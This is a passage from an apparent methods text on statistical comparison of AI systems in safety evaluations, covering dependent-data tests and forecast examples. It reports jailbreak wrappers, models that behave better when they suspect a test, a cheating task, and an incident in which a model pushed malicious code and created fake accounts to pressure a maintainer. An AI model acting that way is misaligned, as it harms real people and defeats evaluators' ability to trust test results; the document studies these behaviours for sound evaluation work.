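The *cluster bootstrap* resamples whole groups instead of single items, and is convenient when the result is more complicated than a simple mean. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) used it in *How I Aligned Your Model* for a multilingual safety test. They turned 200 harmful English requests into templates, translated the templates into other languages, and filled them with different details to produce 216,486 prompts in 60 languages, including harmless ones for measuring over-refusal.

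Because all versions of a request share its content, Neuwinger and colleagues resampled the original requests 2,000 times, keeping all versions of each request together. On the translated prompts, Olmo-3.1-32B gave harmful answers 13.7% of the time (95% interval 12.2% to 15.2%). About 2,000 independent prompts would give an interval of the same width. On prompts adapted to local cultures, Apertus-8B gave harmful answers 12.2% of the time (8.4% to 16.5%). About 250 independent prompts would give an interval that wide, although the test contains 9,463 prompts of this type.

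Resampling families doesn't fix the bootstrap's problem with zero failures. Olmo gave no harmful answers to the original English requests, so its interval runs from 0% to 0%. With 200 requests and no failures, the one-sided upper bound is about 1.5%. The intervals also treat the 60 languages as fixed, so they account for variation across harmful requests but not for how the model would do in another language.

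To compare two systems, the evaluator should score both on the same resampled families and take the difference in each draw. Neuwinger and colleagues did this to measure the effect of jailbreak wrappers, texts placed around a request to get past a model's safety training. Wrappers raised the rate of harmful answers from Apertus-8B by 18.0 points (interval 13.8 to 22.1). For Olmo-3-7B, the change was −2.6 points (interval −7.1 to 2.0). Each comparison used ten wrappers on about 200 families, and treating the ten attempts on each family as independent would have made the evidence look stronger than it was.

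### Which remedy suits which dependence

| Source of dependence | Unit most likely to be independent | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Turns or steps in many separate runs | Run | Cluster by run |
| Turns or steps in one long run | None | Diebold–Mariano test |
| Memory carried between tasks | Session | Cluster by session, or clear the memory |
| Variants of a scenario | Scenario family | Clustered standard error or cluster bootstrap |
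| Agents that copy one another | Network | Run many networks and take one result from each |

If there are enough independent groups, clustering is usually the safer choice because it doesn't assume stationarity within a run or require choosing how many lags to include. The Diebold–Mariano test is most useful when there is only one long series, as there usually is in economics. Evaluators of AI systems can often avoid that situation by starting more runs.

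Clearing an agent's memory between tasks makes the episodes more nearly independent, but it also changes the system under test. If customers will use the agent with its memory on, the evaluator should leave it on and run many separate sessions. Agents that will work in teams should likewise be tested in teams. Testing them one at a time would simplify the statistics, but they may rarely cheat when working alone.

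Sometimes the evaluator can split the data into several series. *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (Lago, Marcjasz and colleagues, 2020) studies markets where an auction sets all 24 hourly prices for the next day at once, so one piece of missing information can spoil all 24 forecasts. An economist can avoid counting them as 24 independent results by running the Diebold–Mariano test separately for each hour, with one observation per day. An evaluator could likewise compare two chatbots on the first turn of every conversation, then on the second, and so on. This shows where in a conversation the systems differ, but running many tests increases the chance of a false positive.

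### Hurricane forecasts

Comparisons of hurricane forecasts involve both kinds of dependence. Forecasters update their predictions every six hours, so consecutive five-day forecasts share 114 of their 120 hours. If a model gets the winds steering a storm wrong, the same error may appear in forecast after forecast. In 2025 the main US weather model, the GFS, repeatedly and wrongly predicted that Hurricane Melissa would turn out to sea. Gizmodo reports that the model's average five-day error for the storm was more than 500 miles.

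A season can therefore produce hundreds of forecasts but only a few independent tests. Michigan Public (2025) counts 13 named storms in the Atlantic that year, and a storm that lasts less than five days gives no five-day error. If 13 storms gave ten five-day forecasts each, and the loss differences within a storm had a correlation of 0.8, the 130 forecasts would carry about as much information as 16 independent ones.

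Google DeepMind's AI model predicted hurricane tracks more accurately than any other publicly available model in 2026. According to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), it beat the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts by up to 30% at five days. The comparison covers the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to September 6. The article reports average errors, but its text gives no number of storms, confidence interval or statistical test. Google DeepMind (2026) also reports an average advantage, saying that its model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

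Some technical comparisons deal with part of the problem. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) compares DeepMind's newest model with its predecessor on the same cases, which removes differences in difficulty but leaves forecasts of the same storm dependent. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) analyzes 106 storms from 2021–2023 and 41 from 2025, using models that produce ensembles, or sets of slightly different forecasts. It averages each ensemble member's errors over a storm's whole life, so successive forecasts no longer count separately. But its bootstrap resamples members instead of storms. Members that forecast the same storm tend to share errors, so the resulting bands are probably too narrow.

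The official forecasts add more serial dependence. According to Local 10, the National Hurricane Center adjusts its forecasts gradually because a prediction that jumps around every few hours is hard to act on. An official forecast that starts in the wrong place may therefore stay wrong for longer than a model that jumps to a new track. For Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had much smaller track errors overall, but James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center who supplied the data, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track faster. A loss based on average distance doesn't account for that steadiness.

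The simplest remedy is to average the loss differences within each storm and test the storm averages. Suppose 15 storms lasted long enough for five-day forecasts, and the AI model's advantage averaged 30% per storm, with a standard deviation of 60 percentage points between storms. The standard error would be 60/√15, or 15.5 points, so the advantage would be 1.9 standard errors from zero, less than the 2.1 or so needed for significance with 15 storms. If a second season of 15 storms gave the same results, the advantage would be significant, at 2.7 standard errors from zero.

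These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a second season is more useful than extra forecasts of the same storms. DeepMind's model also beat the official track forecasts at most lead times in 2025, so its advantage is less likely to be luck, although the 30% figure remains uncertain.

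## Tests that stay reliable in short, dependent series

The Diebold–Mariano test treats two forecasters as differing in accuracy when its statistic is beyond ±1.96, a threshold that is only right for long series. In *ForeComp*, a paper on software for comparing forecasts, Shin and Schor (2026) simulated pairs of equally accurate forecasters to measure how often the test wrongly finds a difference. With 25 forecasts, the original version of the test did so about 12% of the time when the forecasts were made three periods ahead and about 35% of the time when they were made 12 periods ahead, instead of 5%. Someone comparing two agents over 25 related tasks faces the same problem.

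### Why short series cause false alarms

The test needs an estimate of the long-run variance, and in a short series the estimate is usually too low. One reason is that the sample autocovariances use deviations from the sample mean, which is always closer to the data than the true mean is. The deviations also sum to zero, so adding up the autocovariances at every lag, with full weight, gives

γ̂₀ + 2(γ̂₁ + … + γ̂ₙ₋₁) = (1/*n*) × [Σ(*d*ₜ − *d̄*)]² = 0,

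whatever the data are. Including only a few lags avoids this absurd result but not the bias. For 20 independent loss differences and three lags, the estimate is on average 68% of the true value. If the differences are positively correlated at lags the evaluator left out, it is lower still.

The variance estimate also differs a good deal from sample to sample, and the normal distribution does not account for this. When the estimate is low by chance, the test statistic is too large. Even with ten independent differences and an unbiased variance estimate, a threshold of 1.96 gives a false-alarm rate of about 8%.

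Including more lags captures more of the dependence but makes the estimate noisier. For 75 forecasts made one period ahead, Shin and Schor raised the cut-off *M* from 4 to 12 and kept the threshold at 1.96. The false-alarm rate rose from 5.9% to 9.9%.

### The Harvey–Leybourne–Newbold correction

The best-known remedy comes from Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*. It multiplies the statistic by a factor below 1,

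corrected DM = DM × √{[*n* + 1 − 2*h* + *h*(*h* − 1)/*n*] / *n*},

and takes the threshold from the *t* distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails than the normal. Here *h* is the number of periods ahead, and the variance estimate includes *h* − 1 lags at full weight. For independent differences, the expression under the root is exactly the ratio of the average variance estimate to the true variance, so the factor undoes the bias.

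With *n* = 20 and *h* = 4, the factor is √(13.6/20) = 0.825. A statistic of 2.3 becomes 1.90, which is below the threshold of 2.09, and the p-value rises from 0.02 to about 0.07.

When *h* = 1, the corrected test includes no lags and is the ordinary paired *t*-test. An AI evaluation rarely has a natural value of *h* above 1. One exception is a grader that scores overlapping windows of four turns. Neighbouring scores then share up to three turns, so *h* = 4 is a sensible choice.

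The formula assumes that the software divides every autocovariance by *n*, even though only *n* − *l* pairs are *l* places apart. An early version of the Python package described in *Matrix-Aware Proper Scoring Rules and Significance Testing for Correlation and Covariance Forecasts* (2026) divided by *n* − *l* instead. The developers didn't notice the mistake until they tried values of *h* above 1, because the two conventions agree at lag zero.

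The correction cannot help when the variance estimate is negative. In the 2017 simulations by Harvey and colleagues, this happened about 20% of the time with 16 forecasts made six periods ahead, and about 40% with eight. Diebold and Mariano had suggested treating a negative estimate as zero, which makes the statistic infinite and the difference automatically significant. With eight forecasts, that rule raised the false-alarm rate of a test at the 10% level to almost 50%. Counting negative estimates as "no difference" kept the rate much lower, but it still reached about 16% in some designs.

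### Fixed-smoothing tests

Another approach accepts that the variance estimate is noisy and raises the threshold to allow for it. In a *fixed-smoothing* test, the threshold depends on how much averaging went into the estimate. With the declining weights from the previous section and a cut-off of *M* lags, let *b* = *M*/*n*. The threshold for a two-sided test at the 5% level is then approximately

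1.96 + 2.97*b* + 0.42*b*² − 0.53*b*³.

Shin and Schor's package sets *M* to 1.3√*n*, rounded up. For 120 episodes, that gives *M* = 15, *b* = 0.125 and a threshold of 2.34.

Coroneo and Iacone (2020), in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotic*, apply the same idea to a different variance estimate, based on the *periodogram*. The periodogram measures how much of a series' variation comes from waves of each frequency. The slow waves matter most here, because fast ups and downs largely cancel in the mean while slow swings do not. For a wave that completes *j* cycles over the whole series, the calculation is

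*C*ⱼ = Σ *d*ₜ cos(2π*jt*/*n*) and *S*ⱼ = Σ *d*ₜ sin(2π*jt*/*n*),

and the variance estimate averages over the *m* slowest waves:

σ̂² = (1/*m*) × Σⱼ (*C*ⱼ² + *S*ⱼ²)/*n*, for *j* from 1 to *m*.

The estimate cannot be negative. It also avoids the bias from subtracting the sample mean, because adding a constant to every *d*ₜ leaves *C*ⱼ and *S*ⱼ unchanged. If dependence is weak, the 2*m* sums behave like independent normal variables with equal variance, so √*n* *d̄*/σ̂ approximately follows a *t* distribution with 2*m* degrees of freedom. The threshold is 4.30 for *m* = 1, 2.45 for *m* = 3 and 2.31 for *m* = 4.

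In the previous section, an autocorrelation of 0.5 widened the interval for agents A and B to ±12.0 points, assuming the evaluator knew the long-run variance. If the evaluator instead estimated it with *m* = 4, and the estimate happened to equal the true value, the interval would be ±14.1 points.

The simulations in *ForeComp* include several of these tests but not the periodogram test. The most similar test they include is a cosine test, which uses only cosine waves. The table gives average false-alarm rates at the 5% level for series of 75 forecasts in which the dependence lasts longer than the original test assumes.

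| Test | One period ahead | 12 periods ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Original Diebold–Mariano | 4.7% | 16.0% |
| Harvey–Leybourne–Newbold | 4.2% | 10.8% |
| Declining weights, *M* = 4, normal threshold | 5.9% | 12.7% |
| Declining weights, *M* = 12, normal threshold | 9.9% | 11.8% |
| Declining weights, *M* = 12, fixed-smoothing threshold | 4.4% | 5.2% |
| Cosine test | 5.2% | 4.5% |

The two tests with *M* = 12 use the same statistic, so the whole improvement comes from the threshold. Shin and Schor also found no real loss of power after adjusting every test to a false-alarm rate of exactly 5%. With 1,000 forecasts made one period ahead, the fixed-smoothing test detected a difference 81% of the time and the original test 75%. With 75 forecasts, the rates were 13% and 9%, so no choice of test would have made the short series informative.

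Harvey and colleagues included the periodogram test. With 16 forecasts made four periods ahead and strongly correlated errors, its false-alarm rate at the 10% level was 10.1%. They prefer it for forecasts more than one period ahead, but not for forecasts one period ahead (*h* = 1), where the Harvey–Leybourne–Newbold test was more powerful. With eight forecasts, the Harvey–Leybourne–Newbold test detected a difference 71% of the time, compared with 56% for the periodogram test with *m* = 2 and 36% with *m* = 1.

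On real data, the choice of test can determine whether a difference is significant. Shin and Schor compared the Survey of Professional Forecasters' estimates of current US growth with a forecast of no change, over the 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016. The original statistic was 2.79 and the Harvey–Leybourne–Newbold version 2.76, both significant. With declining weights, the statistic was 2.24 for *M* = 4, above the normal threshold of 1.96, and 2.26 for *M* = 9, below its fixed-smoothing threshold of about 2.64. The periodogram test also found no significant difference.

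Shin and Schor recommend trusting the fixed-smoothing results in such cases and plotting the conclusion for a range of cut-offs. For growth, the fixed-smoothing test was significant only when *M* was 3 or less. The survey's forecasts of unemployment four quarters ahead, from 1987 to 1996, beat the forecast of no change at every cut-off, which is much more convincing. The evaluator should still choose the main cut-off before seeing the data, to avoid picking a preferred result from the plot.

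### Choosing the number of waves

A larger *m* gives a steadier variance estimate and a lower threshold, so the test has more power. But it also adds faster waves to the estimate. When successive loss differences are positively correlated, these waves are weaker than the slow ones, so the estimate becomes too low.

In a 2021 version of their work on strong dependence, Coroneo and Iacone simulated series of 50 loss differences with first-order autocorrelation and random shocks with a standard deviation of 1. Each cell below gives the false-alarm rate when the true mean difference was 0, then the detection rate when it was 1.

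| Autocorrelation | *m* = 1 | *m* = 3 | *m* = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% / 91% | 5% / 100% | 5% / 100% |
| 0.5 | 5% / 50% | 6% / 87% | 16% / 98% |
| 0.75 | 6% / 21% | 10% / 50% | 34% / 81% |
| 0.9 | 9% / 14% | 25% / 38% | 57% / 68% |
| 0.99 | 43% / 43% | 73% / 73% | 87% / 88% |

At an autocorrelation of 0.5, moving from one wave to three raises the detection rate by 37 points and the false-alarm rate by only about one point. Moving to 13 waves raises the detection rate by another 11 points but more than doubles the false-alarm rate. A common rule sets the number of waves, *m*, to the cube root of *n*, rounded down, which gives 3 here and 4 for 120 episodes. This is a reasonable default when dependence is moderate, but at an autocorrelation of 0.75 it produces twice the intended false-alarm rate. An evaluator who suspects dependence that strong should use fewer waves and accept a lower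 detection rate.

### Tests on block averages

Ibragimov and Müller proposed a simpler method in 2010. The evaluator cuts the series into *K* consecutive blocks, averages the loss differences in each block, and applies an ordinary *t*-test to the averages:

*t* = √*K* × (mean of the block averages) / (standard deviation of the block averages),

with *K* − 1 degrees of freedom. If the blocks are long compared with the dependence, only the observations near a boundary are related to those in the next block, so the averages are nearly independent. Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, prove that the *t* distribution is correct in long series if the loss differences are stationary and their dependence fades fast enough.

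The usual test does badly on skewed data. In one design with 100 observations, the Diebold–Mariano test with declining weights had a false-alarm rate of 20%, compared with 6% for a block test with two blocks. With even more skewed data, the rates were 46% and 12%.

Two blocks are rarely practical, because with one degree of freedom the t-statistic must exceed 12.7. In Shin and Schor's simulations with 1,000 forecasts, a block test detected a difference 19% of the time with two blocks, 57% with five and 71% with ten, after adjustment for false alarms. Using more blocks increases power but makes the blocks shorter and less independent. In one of Shin and Schor's designs, five blocks gave a false-alarm rate of nearly 10% even in a series of 1,000.

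For an agent's run, it makes sense to put the block boundaries where the dependence is weakest, such as between tasks. Cutting in the middle of a task splits the consequences of one mistake across two blocks.

### Self-normalised tests

A *self-normalised* test does not require choosing a number of lags, waves or blocks. It divides the mean by a measure of how far the running total of the series strays from a steady path. Let

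*R*ₜ = (*d*₁ − *d̄*) + … + (*d*ₜ − *d̄*) and *V* = (1/*n*²) × Σ *R*ₜ².

The statistic is √*n* |*d̄*| / √*V*. Strong dependence makes the mean less certain, but it also makes the running total wander further. In long series, the unknown long-run variance scales the numerator and denominator equally, so it cancels. The 5% threshold is about 6.74, much higher than 1.96, because *V* is on a different scale and varies a lot from sample to sample.

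This test is equivalent to the fixed-smoothing test with declining weights and *M* = *n*, so existing simulations show how much power it gives up for convenience. In the 2024 study by Coroneo and Iacone, with 50 observations and no persistence in the forecast errors, it detected a difference 65% of the time, compared with 87% for the version with *M* = 3. At a persistence of 0.9, its false-alarm rate was lower (18% instead of 31%) but still far too high. *Self-normalized tests for multistep conditional predictive ability* (Chen and Lai, 2026) extends the approach to tests of whether context predicts relative performance, which a later section covers.

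A self-normalised test can give a much wider interval when the mean changes during the series. Suppose agents A and B did all 60 routine episodes before the 60 time-pressured ones, with the discordant pairs spread evenly within each half. The running total would fall to −7 and climb back to 0, and the 95% interval for the mean difference would be about ±23 points. If the episodes were independent and came in random order, the median interval would be about ±8 points. The agents' failures are the same in both cases, but the first interval is wider because the test cannot distinguish a planned change of context from slow random drift.

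The standard test has a milder form of this problem. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu show that when the expected loss difference changes over time, the estimated long-run variance is too large. The test then produces fewer false positives than intended and can lose power. They propose a variance estimate that does not subtract one overall mean from the whole series. An evaluator who knows that the context changed halfway through the series can instead analyse the two halves separately.

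### When dependence is too strong

None of these methods works if the dependence lasts about as long as the series. In the bottom row of the table of waves, the test gives a positive result equally often whether or not a difference exists. If a series has an autocorrelation of 0.99, all 50 observations may fall on one side of its true mean, and nothing in the data distinguishes that from a real difference.

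Coroneo and Iacone derive this limit by letting the autocorrelation approach 1 as the series gets longer, with ρ ≈ 1 + *c*/*n* for a fixed negative *c*. The statistic then has the same limiting distribution regardless of the true mean difference. If the variance estimate uses many waves or few lags, the statistic grows without bound as *n* increases, even when the systems are equally good.

Power can fall well before that point. The 2024 simulations compared a biased forecast with one that ignored a useful predictor. With 100 observations, four waves and a persistence of 0.85 in that predictor, the test found a difference 11% of the time when there was none but only 6% when there was one, so a significant result would not have been evidence of a difference.

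Choosing *m* automatically from the data avoids the worst results but does not solve the problem. Coroneo and Iacone suggest testing for a unit root first, but this is of limited help. With 44 quarters of euro-area inflation, the test could not rule out a unit root in most of the series of forecast errors, which they attribute to its low power. Failing to rule one out is therefore a reason for caution, but it does not show that a unit root is present.

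Coroneo and Iacone mention sequential tests that need no assumption about dependence but do require bounded loss differences. They consider this a limitation because squared forecast errors have no upper limit. Safety evaluations with 0-or-1 losses meet the requirement, since those losses can only differ by −1, 0 or 1. But these tests compare the systems' expected losses at each step, given everything that happened before it. If agent A made an early mistake that spoiled the rest of a run, the test would take the spoiled state as given when comparing later steps. Even a confident result for one run may be weak evidence about how the systems would compare in the next.

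### What ten long runs can establish

If ten runs started separately and shared no memory, the evaluator can apply a *t*-test to the ten run averages, as with the storms in the previous section. This is the block test with each run as a block, and the evaluator doesn't have to choose lags or waves.

Suppose the 120 office episodes came from ten sessions of 12, and A's failures minus B's in the ten sessions were 3, 2, 2, 1, 0, 0, −1, −2, −2 and −3. The standard deviation of these differences is 2 failures, so the standard error of the mean is 2/√10 = 0.63 failures per session, or 5.3 points per episode. The threshold for nine degrees of freedom is 2.26, which gives an interval of ±11.9 points. The clustered formula from the previous section, with the normal threshold, would give ±9.8 points, which is too narrow because ten groups are too few for the normal approximation.

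Ten runs give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true gap is at least about as large as the standard deviation between runs. In this example that standard deviation is 17 points, so if A failed 10% of the time, B would have to fail about 27% of the time. Twenty runs would lower the detectable gap to about 11 points.

The *t*-test also assumes that the run averages are roughly normally distributed. A sign test avoids this assumption by counting only which agent did better in each run. With ten runs and no ties, one agent has to win at least nine for the difference to be significant at the 0.05 level (p = 0.02), since eight wins give a p-value of 0.11. But the test ignores the size of each difference, so a narrow win counts as much as a disastrous loss.

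Runs often differ in length, since an agent that gets stuck may stop early. Taking the mean of the per-run averages gives a five-step run the same weight as a 500-step run. This is appropriate for estimating how a typical run will go, but not if the harm depends on the total number of unsafe steps.

Ten runs can reveal a large difference in safety, but they cannot show that two good agents are equally safe. If an agent completes all ten without a failure, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its failure rate is still 26%.

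### When failures are very rare

When almost every loss difference is zero, the number of discordant pairs matters far more than the length of the series. Suppose A fails once in each of four of the ten runs and B never fails. A *t*-test on the run averages gives a statistic of 2.45 and a p-value of about 0.04. The sign test uses only the four runs in which the agents differ. If the agents were equally safe, all four would favour the same one with probability 2 × (½)⁴ = 0.125, which is the sign test's p-value. The sign test is right here, and the *t*-test is too confident because four ones and six zeros are far from normally distributed.

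The corrections in this section don't fix this because they address the variance estimate, and the problem comes from the shape of the data. *Comparing tail forecasts* (Coelho, 2026) shows this for forecasts that give a range meant to contain the outcome, say, 99% of the time. The score includes a small penalty for the width of the range and a large one for each miss. A forecaster whose ranges are too narrow therefore scores slightly better every day until an outcome falls outside them.

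Coelho simulated two forecasters with equal expected scores over 250 days. The Diebold–Mariano test was supposed to limit false positives favouring the forecaster with narrower ranges to 2.5%, but the rate was 12% with normally distributed errors and 19% with fat-tailed ones. Across Coelho's simulation designs, the Harvey–Leybourne–Newbold correction and a fixed-smoothing test changed the false-positive rate by at most 1.5 percentage points. The rate was more than double the intended level in every case with fewer than 25 expected misses.

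This bias arises when the loss combines small, frequent losses with rare, large ones. It does not arise with pure 0-or-1 losses, because neither system gains anything between failures. Suppose a cautious agent asks for an unnecessary confirmation in every episode, for a loss of 0.01. A careless agent never asks, but on average it deletes a customer's records once in 500 episodes, for a loss of 10. The careless agent's expected loss is 0.02 per episode, twice the cautious agent's. But 120 episodes have a 79% chance of containing no deletion, and the careless agent will then have done better in every one of them. In that case, if the loss from a confirmation varied slightly, the Diebold–Mariano statistic would be enormous.

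In Coelho's simulations, a *bootstrap-t* test largely corrects the problem. It draws new samples from the data, computes the statistic in each one relative to the observed mean, and takes its thresholds from the resulting distribution, which can be lopsided. The test wrongly favoured the narrower forecaster at most 3.6% of the time, except in a design with four expected misses, where the rate was 6.4%. If the data are dependent, the evaluator has to resample blocks or whole runs. But resampling cannot produce a disaster that is missing from the original sample, so the bootstrap would not fix the comparison of the careless and cautious agents.

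More episodes help only to the extent that they contain more failures. Coelho used a test that remains valid however often one checks the results, and recorded when it could first distinguish a forecaster whose ranges were too narrow from a correct one. As the intended miss rate fell from 20% to 0.5%, the number of days required rose roughly in inverse proportion, but the median number of misses stayed between 191 and 237. That count depends on the size of the difference between the forecasters and on the method, so it is not a target for safety tests.

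For rare failures, an evaluator can look for episodes that provoke more of them, or score near misses, such as an agent that starts to delete a file and then stops. Both methods provide more data, but they don't directly measure how often severe failures normally occur, and an agent with fewer near misses may not have fewer severe failures. Reporting everyday losses and severe failures separately is also better than adding them up, because a long record of small gains could otherwise hide the lack of evidence about severe failures.

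### Which test suits which data

| Data | Suitable test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ten or more separate runs, failures fairly common | *t*-test on run averages | Detects only large gaps |
| Separate runs, failures rare | Sign test on the runs that favour one system | Needs at least six such runs |
| One short series, no serial dependence | Harvey–Leybourne–Newbold with *h* = 1 | False alarms if there is dependence after all |
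| One series, moderate dependence of unknown length | Fixed-smoothing test, with *m* near the cube root of *n* | False alarms when autocorrelation is high |
| One long series with natural breaks | Block *t*-test with five to ten blocks | Low power |
| One series, no basis for choosing lags or waves | Self-normalised test | Low power, sensitive to changes in the mean |
| Small regular costs and some severe failures | Bootstrap-t test, resampling runs or blocks | Unreliable with only a handful of failures |
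| One series that drifts for most of its length | None of these; start more runs | Cost of the extra runs |

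## What counts as a context for comparing systems

Agents A and B tie over all 120 episodes, but A does better in the routine ones and B does better under time pressure. An evaluator could also group the episodes by weekday, by length of reply or by whether A failed, but some of these groupings are worthless. B failed in only three of the 12 episodes in which A failed, so B looks 75 points safer in that group, and A looks 75 points safer in the 12 in which B failed. Grouping by failures would produce such gaps even between two equally safe agents.

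### Three conditions

A usable context meets three conditions:

- *The evaluator knows it before the systems respond.* Otherwise the systems' behavior can decide which episodes go into which group.
- *It is the same for both systems.* Otherwise an episode may belong to one group for A and another for B, and the evaluator cannot pair the results.
- *Somebody can observe it in deployment.* Otherwise nobody can tell how often it occurs or act on the finding.

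Economists' conditional tests, which the next section explains, formally require only that the context be known in advance. Hoga and Dimitriadis (2021), in *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error*, define these tests using variables that the forecaster could have known one period earlier.

| Candidate | Known beforehand | Same for both systems | Observable in deployment |
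|---|---|---|---|
| Language of the request | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Turn number | Yes | Only with a shared script | Yes |
| Tool access | Yes | Only if both get the same tools | Yes |
| Time pressure | Yes, if the instructions state a deadline | Yes | If the user mentions it |
| Topic of the request | Yes | Yes | Yes, with some errors |
| Harmful intent | Yes, if the evaluator wrote the request | Yes | Rarely |
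| Suspicion of a test | No | No | Rarely |

Two chatbots at the same turn number can be in different contexts. By turn 7, each is replying to a conversation it helped write, and one that refused at turn 2 may never reach turn 7. The evaluator can give both the same first six turns, but this tests them on a conversation that neither would have produced.

Tool access is a context only when both systems get the same tools in a given episode. If A can search the web and B cannot, the tools are part of the systems. Whether an agent used a tool is never a context, because the agent decides that during the episode. Likewise, a deadline in the instructions is a context, but the minutes left at step 20 are not, because they depend on how fast the agent worked.

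Types of request are hard to use as contexts in deployment. An evaluator who wrote a harmful request knows its intent, but a company that receives the same words from a customer usually has to guess. Topic is a better context because a filter can detect a question about explosives regardless of why somebody asked it.

### Why suspicion of a test is not a context

*Evaluation awareness* is a system's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will look safer than it is. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 that AISI examined considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

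One problem with setting those cases aside and comparing systems on the rest is that hardly any would remain. At that rate, 120 episodes would leave about five, and even five episodes without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

The more basic problem is that suspicion comes from the system. Suppose systems G and H each run 300 episodes, and G fails as often as H in each kind of episode. Suspicion doesn't change how often either system fails, but H is quicker to suspect a test.

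| Kind of episode | Episodes | Failures by each system | G suspects a test | H suspects a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly artificial | 100 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Ambiguous | 100 | 10 | No | Yes |
| Realistic | 100 | 30 | No | No |

G fails 2% of the episodes in which it suspects a test and 20% of the rest. H fails 6% and 30%, respectively. H therefore looks more dangerous in both groups, although each system fails 14% of the episodes overall. The ambiguous episodes fall into different groups for the two systems, so comparing the systems within each group means comparing unlike episodes.

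Real models differ in how often they suspect a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found evaluation awareness in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures come from a judge that scores evidence about the model's internal state. A transcript counts only if the evidence connects the suspicion to a choice the model made, so merely considering the possibility of a test is not enough. This criterion makes the label even less suitable for sorting transcripts, because the label depends partly on the behavior the evaluator wants to compare.

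cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic reports how common awareness is without estimating how much it changes behavior. A model could suspect every test and still act as it would with real users, a property that cheema calls *evaluation invariance*. The share of suspicious transcripts cannot establish whether Mythos 5.2 has it.

### Varying the signs of a test

An evaluator can assign the cues that lead a model to believe it is being tested, though not the belief itself. Each episode runs in two versions, one with an obvious sign of testing and one without, and both systems face both versions. The evaluator then knows the cue beforehand, and it is the same for both systems. The cue is also easy to relate to deployment, where requests seldom contain signs that they belong to a benchmark.

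peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried this on a task that offers a tempting way to cheat. The cue was one added line, which told the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model cheats less in both versions, but its advantage doubles from 23 to 46 points when the line is present. A developer who tested only with the line would overstate the improvement. peralice calls the work tentative. peralice also chose the cue that had looked most telling in earlier experiments, so a typical cue probably has a smaller effect.

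The experiment measures the effect of the line, which is not quite the effect of suspicion. If the line changes behavior only by making the model more suspicious, and never makes it less so, then

effect of suspicion = change in failure rate / change in the share of suspicious episodes.

If a line raised the share of episodes in which the model suspects a test from 50% to 90% and lowered the failure rate from 20% to 8%, the estimated effect would be −12/0.4, or 30 points fewer failures in the episodes where the line changed the model's view. This assumes that the line affects failures only by making the model suspect a test, which is doubtful because a line about measuring behavior may also remind the model to behave. The method also fails for a model that already suspects a test 96% of the time, since an extra cue can change its view in at most 4% of episodes. For such a model, the evaluator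 has to remove cues instead, and AISI has built a tool to do this by simulating realistic deployment environments.

A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave better. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking ability, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer (AISI, 2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of the 43 runs. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

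Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. An evaluator who discarded those episodes could miss such failures. Good behavior in a suspected test is weaker evidence, because a model that behaves well only under observation would also behave well there. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. Running old and new models with and without the cues that suggest a test would address this fairly directly.

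### When the labels are wrong

Even a legitimate context is useful only if the evaluator labels the episodes correctly. Suppose somebody sorts the 120 office episodes by skimming the instructions and mislabels 10% of each kind at random. The group labelled routine then contains 54 routine episodes and six time-pressured ones, and A's expected advantage in that group falls from 11.7 to 9.3 points. If a share *e* of each kind gets the wrong label and the two kinds are equally common, the gap between the contexts is multiplied by 1 − 2*e*. Detecting the gap then takes about 1/(1 − 2*e*)² times as many episodes, or 1.6 times as many for *e* = 10% and 2.8 times as many for *e* = 20%.

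Random errors of this kind hide differences between systems but don't create them, because two systems that do equally well in every true context also do equally well in any mixture of those contexts. When one context is rare, the errors can hide much of the difference. In an office where 100 of every 1,000 tasks are time-pressured, the same 10% error rate would mean that 90 of them are labelled correctly and 90 routine tasks are wrongly labelled time-pressured. Half of the tasks labelled time-pressured would then be routine, and A and B would look equally safe in that group.

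Errors in the measured *outcome* are a separate problem and can make equal systems look different. Hoga and Dimitriadis study this for economic forecasts, which economists score against official figures that later turn out to be wrong. For the first quarter of 2008, the first three published estimates suggested that the US economy was growing, but later data indicate a decline of almost 2.5%.

Whether such errors matter depends on the loss. If the official figure equals the true outcome *Y* plus an unpredictable error ε with mean zero, the expected squared error of a forecast *x* is

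E(*Y* + ε − *x*)² = E(*Y* − *x*)² + Var(ε).

The extra term is the same for both forecasters, so it cancels in the loss difference. In simulations with 50 to 500 forecasts, the conditional test's false-alarm rate stayed close to 5% however noisy the figures were, but noisier figures reduced its power. Better figures also helped when Hoga and Dimitriadis compared short-range with long-range forecasts of real growth data, where the latest official figures gave a smaller p-value than the first release in all 12 comparisons.

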